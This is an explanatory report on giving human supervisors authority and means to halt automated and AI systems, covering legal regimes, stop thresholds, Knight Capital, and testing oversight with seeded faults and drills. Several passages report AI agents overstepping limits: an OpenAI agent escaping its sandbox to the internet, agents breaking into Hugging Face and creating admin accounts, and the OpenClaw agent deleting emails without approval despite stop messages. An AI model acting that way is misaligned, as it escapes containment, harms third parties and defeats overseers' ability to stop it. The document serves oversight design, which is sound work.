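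A standard may give more detail. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. It also has sections on reaction time, overload and conflict, and cases where a person can't intervene in real time. DIN set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for comments, so the text may still change. The draft is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may affect the stop control more than the employment terms of the person using it. A separate international draft, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for consultation until February 2026.

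### Authority to change a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this restriction just by having an employee approve each decision. The human involvement must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer lacks authority or competence, the decision still counts as solely automated.

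Courts have also considered how much influence human reviewers have in practice. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that human review of Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts had been little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. This can be true even if a bank employee has the formal power to ignore the score.

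The GDPR test is useful because it requires both the power to change a decision, which a junior clerk who spots an error may lack, and the competence to understand it, which a director may lack. However, the test concerns decisions about individuals. A supervisor could pass it for every order they open and still have no power to stop the 125 faulty decisions an hour.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has criticised the assumption that operators have real authority. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which offers no legal interpretation, argues that people may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system turns out to be right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge it when the data are complex.

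The paper's example for this point is weak because it concerns outside advisers rather than operators supervising the system. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The paper's case of Polish job centres fits much better. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the classification, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Heavy workloads, poor training and unclear rules also held advisers back, so the managers' actions explain only some of the failure.

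The paper also describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A written power to override won't change this if staff believe the company wants the system to run. The EDPS concludes that operators can exercise their authority only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding the system.

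Formal authority can also expose a supervisor to blame. After an accident, the owner can point out that the supervisor had the power to stop the system and didn't use it. The EDPS warns against using supervisors as scapegoats and suggests that investigators ask why the organisation allowed an unmanageable number of alerts.

### Reactors, aircraft, cars and markets

Other industries worked out parts of halt authority long before the AI Act.

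US nuclear rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running, with a senior operator in the control room. ANSI N18.7, an industry standard that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed in the 1970s, gives the operator the authority and responsibility to shut the reactor down if they judge its safety to be in jeopardy, or if a reading passes the automatic shutdown point and the reactor doesn't shut down. Operators must also believe their instruments and respond conservatively unless someone proves the readings wrong.

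The operator can shut down the reactor without approval, but a senior operator must first approve any emergency departure from the plant's licence conditions. A senior operator must also be present during recovery from an unplanned shutdown, and the commission must authorise the restart if the reactor exceeded a safety limit.

Under US aviation rules, the captain is the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft and may break flight rules as far as an emergency requires, though the regulator can demand a written report afterwards. The captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for releasing an airline flight, so both must agree before it departs, but the captain can divert it alone.

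Aviation law also gives some protection to people who turn out to be wrong. Under the Tokyo Convention of 1963, a captain who has reasonable grounds to restrain or remove a passenger is immune from lawsuits over how the passenger was treated. In *Eid v. Alaska Airlines* (2010), a US appeals court held that this immunity covers only reasonable measures. It left a jury to decide whether a captain had acted reasonably when he diverted a flight and had passengers removed. A 2014 EU regulation forbids employers from penalising aviation staff for what they disclose in safety reports, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The regulation covers only reporting, but owners could protect people who halt a system by mistake, with the same exceptions.

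Since 2021, German law has required every driverless car to have a "technical supervisor", who must be a human being. The supervisor can deactivate the driving function at any time and must do so immediately if the car signals that it is necessary. The car then puts itself into a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping somewhere safe. If a car has stopped because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The car's keeper must make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's duties and must insure that person against liability.

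An EU regulation from 2017 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must at all times have access to it or be able to contact someone who does, but the regulation doesn't require any particular person to have the power to use it alone. The regulation also requires a limit on how often an algorithm can repeat a strategy. Once the algorithm reaches the limit, it shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on.

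The US market access rule of 2010 relies on prevention. Brokers must have automatic checks, under their own direct control, that block orders which exceed preset limits or appear to be errors. The rule doesn't explicitly require a kill switch, and it was already in force when Knight Capital's trading software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes in 2012. In 2015 the US futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed requiring firms to be able to disengage their algorithms and cancel their orders, but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

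| Regime | What may be stopped | Grounds | Permission first? | If the supervisor is absent | Who may restart | Protection for a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An output or the system | Not specified for the individual | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| US reactors | The reactor | Safety in jeopardy, or failed automatic shutdown | No | A licensed operator must always be at the controls | Plant staff with a senior operator present; sometimes the regulator must authorise | Ban on retaliation for raising safety concerns |
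| US airline captains | The planned flight | Captain's judgement of safety | No | Second in command | Captain and dispatcher release the next flight | Immunity for reasonable measures against passengers |
| German driverless cars | One car's driving function | Any time; compulsory if the car signals it | No | Keeper must ensure cover | Supervisor clears the car's proposed manoeuvre | Compulsory liability insurance |
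| EU algorithmic trading | Any or all unexecuted orders | Emergency | Firm decides | Compliance staff have access or a contact | Designated employee, after an automatic shut-off | None |
| US market access | Orders outside preset limits or apparent errors | Preset limits | No, the control is automatic | Control still works | Not specified | None |

Reactor operators, captains and technical supervisors can all halt their systems without asking permission. Each set of rules took years to develop, for a machine whose safe state was fairly well understood. Safe states are less well understood for software that issues drug orders or moves money. In every row of the table, the weakest entry is protection for the person who halts the system. Retaliation law covers a reactor operator who reports a danger more clearly than one who shuts down a healthy reactor at great expense, and the German insurance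 pays for damage but doesn't stop an employer from dismissing someone for halting the system.

### One person or two

A second person can catch a mistaken or malicious stop, but the system keeps running while they decide. Let *q* be the chance that a suspected failure is real, φ the share of decisions that would be faulty in such a failure, *H* the harm from one faulty decision and *D* the cost of delaying one decision. Pausing is better than running while

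$$q\,\varphi\,H > D$$

Suppose the failure would make one decision in ten faulty, and a faulty decision is 50 times as bad as a delayed one. The supervisor should pause the system if the chance of a real failure is above 20%. Four in five stops made at that threshold would be mistaken, so an owner who punished every mistaken stop would punish people for following a sensible policy.

The same comparison applies while the supervisor waits for a manager's approval. If the manager takes 15 minutes to answer, the system makes about 312 decisions in that time. In a real failure, about 31 of them would be faulty, which is as bad as delaying about 1,560 decisions. A mistaken pause of the same length would delay about 312. It is usually better for the supervisor to pause first and have the manager review the stop than to let the system run until the manager agrees.

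The case for halting a system is weaker if stopping is itself dangerous. During the San Francisco power cut, a stopped robotaxi delayed an ambulance, and some drug orders can't wait either. If a faulty decision were only five times as bad as a delayed one, halting everything would never be worthwhile in this example, even if the failure were certain. But if the fault affected 80% of orders for children, suspending only those orders would be worthwhile once the chance of a real failure passed 25%.

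The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", in which a second person reviews a critical decision. The second person can check the first person's decision afterwards, when there is time, or both can judge independently at the same time. Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the deployer takes no action on a biometric match if the two people disagree. If halting a system needed two people, however, a disagreement would leave a possibly dangerous system running, and one hesitant or corrupt manager could block every justified stop.

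A disgruntled employee or a hacker with a stolen password could still halt the system repeatedly. Personal logins, an unalterable record and an immediate message to the duty manager would discourage some attackers, and a review within 30 minutes would limit the delay from each stop to about 625 decisions. Those safeguards may not be enough where one command can stop a whole fleet of cars. In that case, the owner could let each supervisor stop the cars they are handling, but require approval for a fleet-wide stop from a second person who is already on duty and can answer in seconds.

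### A halt mandate for the running example

The owner could give the ten supervisors this mandate. The time limits are starting points, and drills would show whether they are realistic.

1. Any supervisor on duty may hold a single decision, suspend one type of decision or halt the whole system. They should choose the narrowest measure that they believe will contain the harm.
2. Reasonable suspicion of a serious fault in the system or its monitoring is sufficient grounds. A supervisor must pause the system if two test cases in a row fail to reach the screen, or if 15 or more alerts arrive in each of two consecutive 15-minute periods.
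3. The supervisor needs nobody's permission. They inform the other supervisor and the duty manager immediately after acting. Nobody may order a supervisor not to halt.
4. The system may run only while at least one authorised supervisor is on duty. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within five minutes, the system pauses itself.
5. The duty manager reviews every halt within 30 minutes. Restarting requires the agreement of the manager and a supervisor on duty, who record the cause or why they now consider the suspicion mistaken. If they disagree or nobody can reach the manager, the halt continues and the case goes to a named director.
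6. The owner will not dismiss, discipline or mark down anyone for a halt, or for a decision not to halt, that they made honestly on the information they had. This protection doesn't cover malice, personal gain or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

The chief executive should sign the mandate, because a duty manager's signature wouldn't bind anyone more senior. It should also be part of the supervisors' employment terms, so that a new executive can't quietly withdraw it. The mandate can't prevent a patient or customer from suing over a mistaken halt, but the owner could buy liability cover for its supervisors, as German law requires for those who oversee driverless cars.

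## What makes a stop work in practice?

A supervisor with formal authority to halt a system may still fail to prevent harm. The stop can come too late or affect only part of the system, and some systems are more dangerous when stopped than when running.

### Kinds of stop

In the running example, where the system checks drug orders, the supervisor has several options short of switching everything off:

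| Kind of stop | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | Hold a single order | Does nothing about a fault that many orders share |
| Suspend a class of actions | Hold all orders for children | Misses orders that the software has put in the wrong class |
| Refuse new work | Finish the orders already in progress and accept no more | Faulty work in progress still goes through |
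| Return to manual operation | Pharmacists decide every order | People are much slower |
| Shut down completely | Nobody decides any orders | Urgent patients wait |

The mandate requires supervisors to choose the narrowest stop that will contain the harm, but they often don't know at first how far a fault extends. For example, suspending orders for children won't protect a child whose record lacks a date of birth. When the extent is unclear, it is usually safer to suspend more than seems necessary and then restart the parts that prove sound.

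Returning to manual operation requires enough people. The two supervisors can decide only about 3% of the orders by hand, so the rest wait unless the hospital can call in pharmacists.

### When stopping is harmful

A halted system is in a safe state if it does no further harm. Which state is safe depends on what the system was doing when it stopped.

A robotaxi that stops in a junction can cause a crash or block an ambulance, so it should normally get out of the way first. But moving can also be dangerous. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over towards the kerb, a manoeuvre that would have been sensible after most minor collisions.

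The safe state of a medical pump depends on the drug. If a pump delivers an opioid painkiller too fast, it should stop at once, because an overdose can stop the patient's breathing. If it delivers noradrenaline, which maintains blood pressure in patients with shock, stopping it can be fatal because the drug wears off within minutes. The manufacturer therefore can't define one safe state for every patient.

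Software can also stop halfway through a job. A program that moves money might take it from one account and halt before paying it into the other. Databases prevent this by treating both steps as a single transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. Designers of automated systems can do something similar by marking the points where a job can stop safely, but they have to keep those points close together or the system will be slow to stop.

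When a trading program stops sending orders, the firm still owns whatever it has bought and can keep losing money until it sells.

### How long a stop takes

The time between the start of a fault and the end of the damage has four parts:

$$T = t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{waiting}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{execution}}$$

Waiting is the time before somebody opens the alert, and execution is the time between the command to stop and the system stopping. If damage accrues at a steady rate *r*, the total harm over a time *T* is *rT*.

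Suppose an update makes one in ten drug decisions faulty, or about two faulty decisions a minute. If the detector still catches 90% of faults, alerts arrive at five times the usual rate, and the fifteenth alert comes after about seven minutes. The other times below are assumptions.

| Part | Minutes | Faulty decisions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, until 15 alerts have arrived | 7 | 15 |
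| Waiting, until a supervisor is free | 2 | 4 |
| Decision | 10 | 21 |
| Execution | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 42 |

Halving the decision time would prevent about ten faulty decisions, while halving the execution time would prevent one. In another system, execution might be the slowest part.

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run at OpenAI reached the public internet from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Instant detection would have cut only about 12 minutes from the roughly 2 hours 40 minutes between the agent first getting through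 and the run ending.

Faster stops are possible. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a model taking unsanctioned actions outside a test and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. An hour can still be too long if the damage is happening quickly.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described what happened in a settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

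Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the marker that had once switched that function on. The function originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and didn't retest the function, which no longer stopped when it had traded enough.

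The first warnings came at about 8:01 am, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

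When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server sent orders continuously. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop the orders. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them.

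Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

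While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. When the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its losses came from those positions, so stopping the orders had not put the firm in a safe state. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

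As in the OpenAI case, most of the delay came after people had a warning. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It also found that having someone double-check the installation could have prevented the incident.

### The threshold for halting

The rule for pausing the drug-order system weighed faulty decisions against delayed ones, and the same comparison works for any system. Let *p* be the probability of harm if the system keeps running, *H* the harm that stopping would avert and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is better when

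$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

If a stop costs $20,000 and the harm would cost $1,000,000, stopping is justified when the probability of harm is above 2%. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 stops would turn out to be unnecessary.

This calculation assumes that stopping prevents the whole $1,000,000 loss. If half the damage has already happened or will happen anyway, stopping prevents only $500,000 and the threshold rises to 4%. Past losses don't count for or against stopping, because stopping can't recover them.

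The supervisor can also investigate before deciding. Suppose the $1,000,000 of harm would build up evenly over 50 minutes, and a five-minute check would show for certain whether the fault was real. Stopping immediately costs *C*. Checking first costs nothing if the alert is false, but if the fault is real it costs the damage done during the check plus the cost of stopping. With damage at a rate *r* and a check lasting time *t*, checking first is better when

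$$p < \frac{C}{C + rt}$$

In this example, *rt* is $100,000, so the supervisor should check first if the probability is below about 17% and stop first if it is higher. Most real checks can give the wrong answer, which strengthens the case for stopping first.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. Suppose disconnecting the router would have cost $1 million in lost business. Leaving it running during a five-minute investigation would have made sense only if the chance of a real fault was below about 2%. Knight's staff couldn't have known the rate of loss at the time, but an owner can work out the worst plausible rate in advance and use it to set the rule.

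### Why people with authority hesitate

A stop is certain to cause a loss, and supervisors have to consider how it will look afterwards. Even a necessary stop can look wasteful, because nobody sees the harm it prevented. People also hope, as Knight's team did, that they are about to find the cause and fix it without stopping.

Blame can make hesitation rational for the supervisor even when it is bad for the owner. Let *F* be what the supervisor personally suffers for a false stop and *M* what they suffer for letting a real fault run. A supervisor who considered only these consequences would stop when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*F*, or

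$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a supervisor is blamed equally for missing a real fault and for making a false stop, this private threshold is 50%. If missing a fault is four times as bad for the supervisor as a false stop, the threshold is 20%. To match the owner's threshold of 2%, the blame for a missed fault would have to be 49 times the blame for a false stop. Most people also care about patients or customers, so they would act sooner than this formula predicts, but an owner can't rely on that while punishing false stops.

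OpenAI staff received an early warning before the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI says in its incident report that a security tool flagged unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to an evaluation run, and the on-call responders advised that the run didn't have to be stopped. The break-in came two weeks later. Stopping the June run might not have prevented it, because in early July OpenAI closed the weakness involved and the agents then found another. The company has since promised to clarify who decides to pause such activity and who approves restarting it, which suggests that this had been unclear.

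OpenAI now also requires staff to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This should reduce hesitation, because staff can stop a run without claiming that the danger is real. But in the September incident, a month after OpenAI announced the rule, the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert.

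### Stop-work authority and Toyota's cord

Many companies in dangerous industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had it in April 2010, when a blowout killed 11 people. The crew had misread a crucial pressure test and thought the well was sealed, and people don't use stop-work authority if they see no danger. Fear was probably not the main cause of the disaster, although the US national commission on the spill reported that in a survey on the rig that March, 46% of the crew thought some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

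Evidence about such policies comes largely from surveys and accident investigations like this one. These can show why people didn't stop work in a particular case, but not how many injuries the policy prevents.

Toyota's line-stop cord, the andon cord, is the best-known example of giving workers the power to stop production. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that workstation, and it stops there only if they haven't solved the problem. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a typical worker at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord about a dozen times a shift, and about one of those pulls stopped the line.

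Toyota credits the cord with preventing defects from travelling down the line, but its effect is hard to isolate. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a GM plant in Fremont, California, with Toyota's methods and many of the plant's former workers. Researchers at MIT later counted about 45 assembly defects per 100 cars there, compared with about 130 at a conventional GM plant in Massachusetts. But Fremont had also changed its training, management, supply of parts and relations with the union, so the difference is evidence for the changes as a whole and only weak evidence for the cord itself.

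The frequency of pulls is more useful evidence for how to design a stop. Pulling the cord does little harm because most pulls don't stop the line, and the first response is an offer of help. By the formula for the halting threshold, the less harm a stop does, the weaker the suspicion needed to justify it. A supervisor who can pause one class of drug orders for five minutes while a colleague takes a look will probably do so more readily than one who can only shut down the whole system.

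### The moral crumple zone

People can also face blame for failing to stop a system they had little real power to control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

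In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. They also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not correctly predicted her path, and that Uber had done too little to counter its drivers' tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

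Vasquez made a serious mistake, since she could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, watching for rare failures over long periods, and only she faced criminal charges. The concept is still useful for asking how the blame was divided.

In the formula for a supervisor's private threshold, heavier blame for missed faults makes supervisors stop the system sooner. But blame can change only what the supervisor controls. It won't help someone find one true alert among a thousand, and if supervisors take the blame for missed faults, the owner has less reason to pay for a better detector or a faster stop.

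### AI agents that kept going

A stop command may fail even when the supervisor makes the right decision in time. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to review her email inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails. Yue sent repeated messages from her phone but couldn't stop it, so she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and end its processes there.

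Yue blamed compaction, in which the software compresses earlier text to make room for more. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and her inbox exceeded the limit. Her instruction to wait was lost when the software compressed the earlier text. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that a permanent memory file would have preserved the instruction. However, a model can fail to follow an instruction it still has.

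Someone in a hurry shouldn't have to remember the exact wording of a stop command. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* reports that the single word "stop" should abort whatever the agent is doing, but Yue's screenshots show only other wordings, such as "do not do that". If her account is accurate, the agent's software would have acted on "stop" but passed what she typed to the model as ordinary text. Her posts are the main evidence for the incident, and PC Gamer raises the possibility that it wasn't real.

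Yan uses the case to argue that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily enforced. Yan's software includes a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools. Every request to delete a file or send a message has to pass through the proxy, which can forward it, prompt the user or block it. If the user has forbidden deletion and the proxy recognises the request as a deletion, the emails aren't deleted, whatever the model does.

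A supervisor can also stop an agent at other points, and each relies on something different:

| Where the stop acts | What it relies on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | The model following it | Everything |
| A proxy in front of the tools | Every request passing through the proxy | Actions by another route |
| The agent's passwords and access keys | Other services cancelling access promptly | Jobs those services have already accepted |
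| The agent's process or computer | Staff knowing where every copy is running | Copies elsewhere |

Staff may find it hard to locate every copy of the system they need to stop. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported shutting down all work involving the responsible family of models by 23 July, but staff then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI is now building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type, and to end them automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

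A stop may not reach agents that belong to someone else. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when agents from several organisations interact, no single organisation can control all of them. If a hospital's agent has already placed an order with a supplier's agent, for example, halting the hospital's agent won't cancel the order. The hospital needs an agreement with the supplier on how to cancel orders and how quickly.

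Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. It recommends running the drills while agents are working together, since testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group.

In the running example, a stop control outside the system should withdraw the system's permission to send orders to the pharmacy. The supervisor then watches the count of decisions that have taken effect since the stop. If the count is still rising after a minute, a separate control disconnects the pharmacy link. The two controls shouldn't share software, or one fault could disable both. Urgent orders go to pharmacists by hand, and the pharmacy gets a list of recent orders to check before nurses give the drugs.

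## How can an organisation find out whether its supervision works?

The owner in the running example may still not know how many of the day's ten faults anyone stops, even after improving the alerts, training ten supervisors and testing the stop control. The easiest figures to collect don't measure this.

A log may show that supervisors closed all 209 alerts, but not whether they read them. Override rates are only slightly more useful, because a perfect supervisor and one who dismisses every alert unread would have almost the same rate. A signed procedure records what people agreed to do, but they may not follow it on a night shift.

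Targets based on volume can make supervision worse. EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Staff who skipped the checks would have looked the most productive by those targets.

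Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right standard, but serious harm may be so rare that an owner would wait years for enough cases to judge by. In the meantime, the owner can measure each step between a fault and a successful stop.

| Link | What to measure | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The detector raises an alert | Share of known faults that trigger one | Faults planted before the detector |
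| A supervisor notices it | Time until somebody opens the alert | Software log |
| The supervisor judges it correctly | Catch rate on faulty cases, and wrong interventions on sound ones | Planted cases of both kinds |
| The supervisor acts in time | Share of interventions made before the deadline | Software log |
| The stop works | Time from the command to the last decision that takes effect | Halt drills |
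| All of them together | Faults that somebody finds later | Pharmacists, patients and auditors |

Faults found later put an upper limit on the share that supervisors catch. If supervisors stop six faults a day and pharmacists find one more at the counter, supervisors catch at most six in seven, or 86%. The true share may be much lower, because there may be faults that nobody finds. A rise in the number found later doesn't necessarily mean supervision has got worse, because pharmacists may have become better at reporting faults.

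### False weapons in real bags

Airports measure catch rates with threat image projection (TIP), which places seeded faults in live work. Software sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the software put it there. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, in case it also contains a real weapon. A screener who misses the item gets a message saying so (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The principle is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

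The software typically adds items to 1–4% of bags and records each screener's hit rate, the share of added items they detect. EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain.

A high threat image projection (TIP) score is useful only if it predicts how well people find real weapons. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million added items and 728 screeners. It compared the TIP scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

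However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, lower than their TIP hit rate. TIP can therefore show which screeners are better, or whether a team is improving, but it overstates how many real threats they catch. The odds of finding an item were also about an eighth as high in the hardest covert tests as in the easiest, so a tester can greatly raise or lower the catch rate by choosing the cases.

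Some of the added items are easy to spot because they look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and about a third of the images had either a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images where the software put the item among loose things in a tray, but 8% of those where it put the item in a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise such flaws can raise their scores without getting better at finding weapons.

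Frequent testing also changes the performance it measures, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Airports use TIP partly for that reason. Screeners benefit as long as the testing continues, but their scores don't show how they would do without it. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no added item.

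An organisation can use seeded faults to find out when people need a break, as well as how well they detect faults. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study of records from threat image projection (TIP), which inserts fake threats into X-ray images. When the workload was high, detection began to fall after ten minutes.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn the stored images or warn each other about them. An owner who wants accurate results should tell supervisors that seeded faults exist, give them immediate feedback, and use the results mainly to improve the system and the training.

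### How many seeded faults are enough?

In the running example, a seeded fault could be a copy of a real drug order with the dose changed to a dangerous one. The software must keep the copy from reaching the pharmacy, whatever the supervisor decides. Putting faults into the detector's input tests the detector and the supervisors together. To test the supervisors alone, the owner should put the faults directly among the alerts.

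Suppose the supervisors catch 29 seeded faults out of 29. If their true catch rate were 90%, the chance of such a run would be

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

If the catch rate were below 90%, a run this good would happen less than 5% of the time, so the owner can say with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least 90%. With one miss, the owner needs 46 seeded faults to make the same claim. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% requires 299 seeded faults with no misses.

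A miss doesn't show that the team is bad. Supervisors who truly catch 95% of faults would catch all 29 only about 23% of the time. The result also applies only to faults like the seeded ones. If all 29 were overdoses, the test wouldn't measure how well supervisors catch drugs given to the wrong patient.

At two seeded faults a day, the test takes 15 days. A small team should measure its performance as a team, because rating individual supervisors takes far longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 items per screener were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a stricter standard when a score has consequences for the individual. At two faults a day, giving each of the ten supervisors 100 would take 500 days. Seeding 20 a day would cut this to 50 days, but would take up an hour of the supervisors'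 time every day. It would also raise the share of alerts with something to find from 4% to 13%, which would probably make the supervisors more careful than usual.

### What an audit can find

Seeded faults cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought of. To look for others, the owner can have an expert check a random sample of decisions that raised no alert.

About one fault a day lies among the 9,791 such decisions. A sample of 300 would include it with a probability of

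$$\frac{300}{9{,}791} \approx 3\%$$

Checking that sample takes 15 hours at three minutes per decision. If the owner did this every day for a month, the chance of finding at least one missed fault would be about 60%, assuming that the auditor recognised it after looking at thousands of sound decisions.

A random audit that finds no faults is weak evidence that a detector works well. If a sample of 300 decisions contains no faults, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all decisions are faulty. But 1% of 9,791 decisions is 98 faults a day, about ten times the system's normal total. Random audits are more useful for noticing that a detector has failed badly.

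Risk-weighted sampling makes an auditor more likely to find missed faults by checking riskier decisions more often. About 800 decisions score just below the detector's threshold. One in a thousand of these is faulty, which is ten times the rate among all decisions without an alert. If the auditor checks 200 of them and 100 of the other decisions without an alert, the chance of finding the day's missed fault rises from 3% to about 20%.

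The auditor must then correct for the uneven sampling. Each fault found among the 800 counts as four, because the auditor checked one in four of those decisions, and each fault found among the rest counts as 90. The smaller sample still matters, because the worst failures may be decisions the detector scores as normal. An owner can also check more of the orders that could do the most damage, such as those for powerful drugs.

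### Unannounced halt drills

The training drills described earlier are on the calendar, so supervisors arrive prepared. An unannounced drill tests what happens when they aren't.

In the running example, a manager could replay enough old alerts to reach the rate at which the mandate requires a pause, then time how long the supervisors take to order the pause and how long decisions continue to take effect afterwards. The manager should also record whether the urgent orders reached a pharmacist and whether anyone restarted the system without the required agreement.

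Some drills have to stop the real system, because a rehearsal on a copy can't show whether the real stop works. A drill might have revealed the problem with the automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September 2026. To limit harm from the drill, the owner can stop one type of order at a quiet hour, with extra pharmacists ready and a person who can call off the drill if a real emergency occurs.

Drills are too rare to establish a success rate. An organisation that runs four a year would need more than seven years to record 29 successful halts. Drills are still worth running because a single failure shows that something needs repair.

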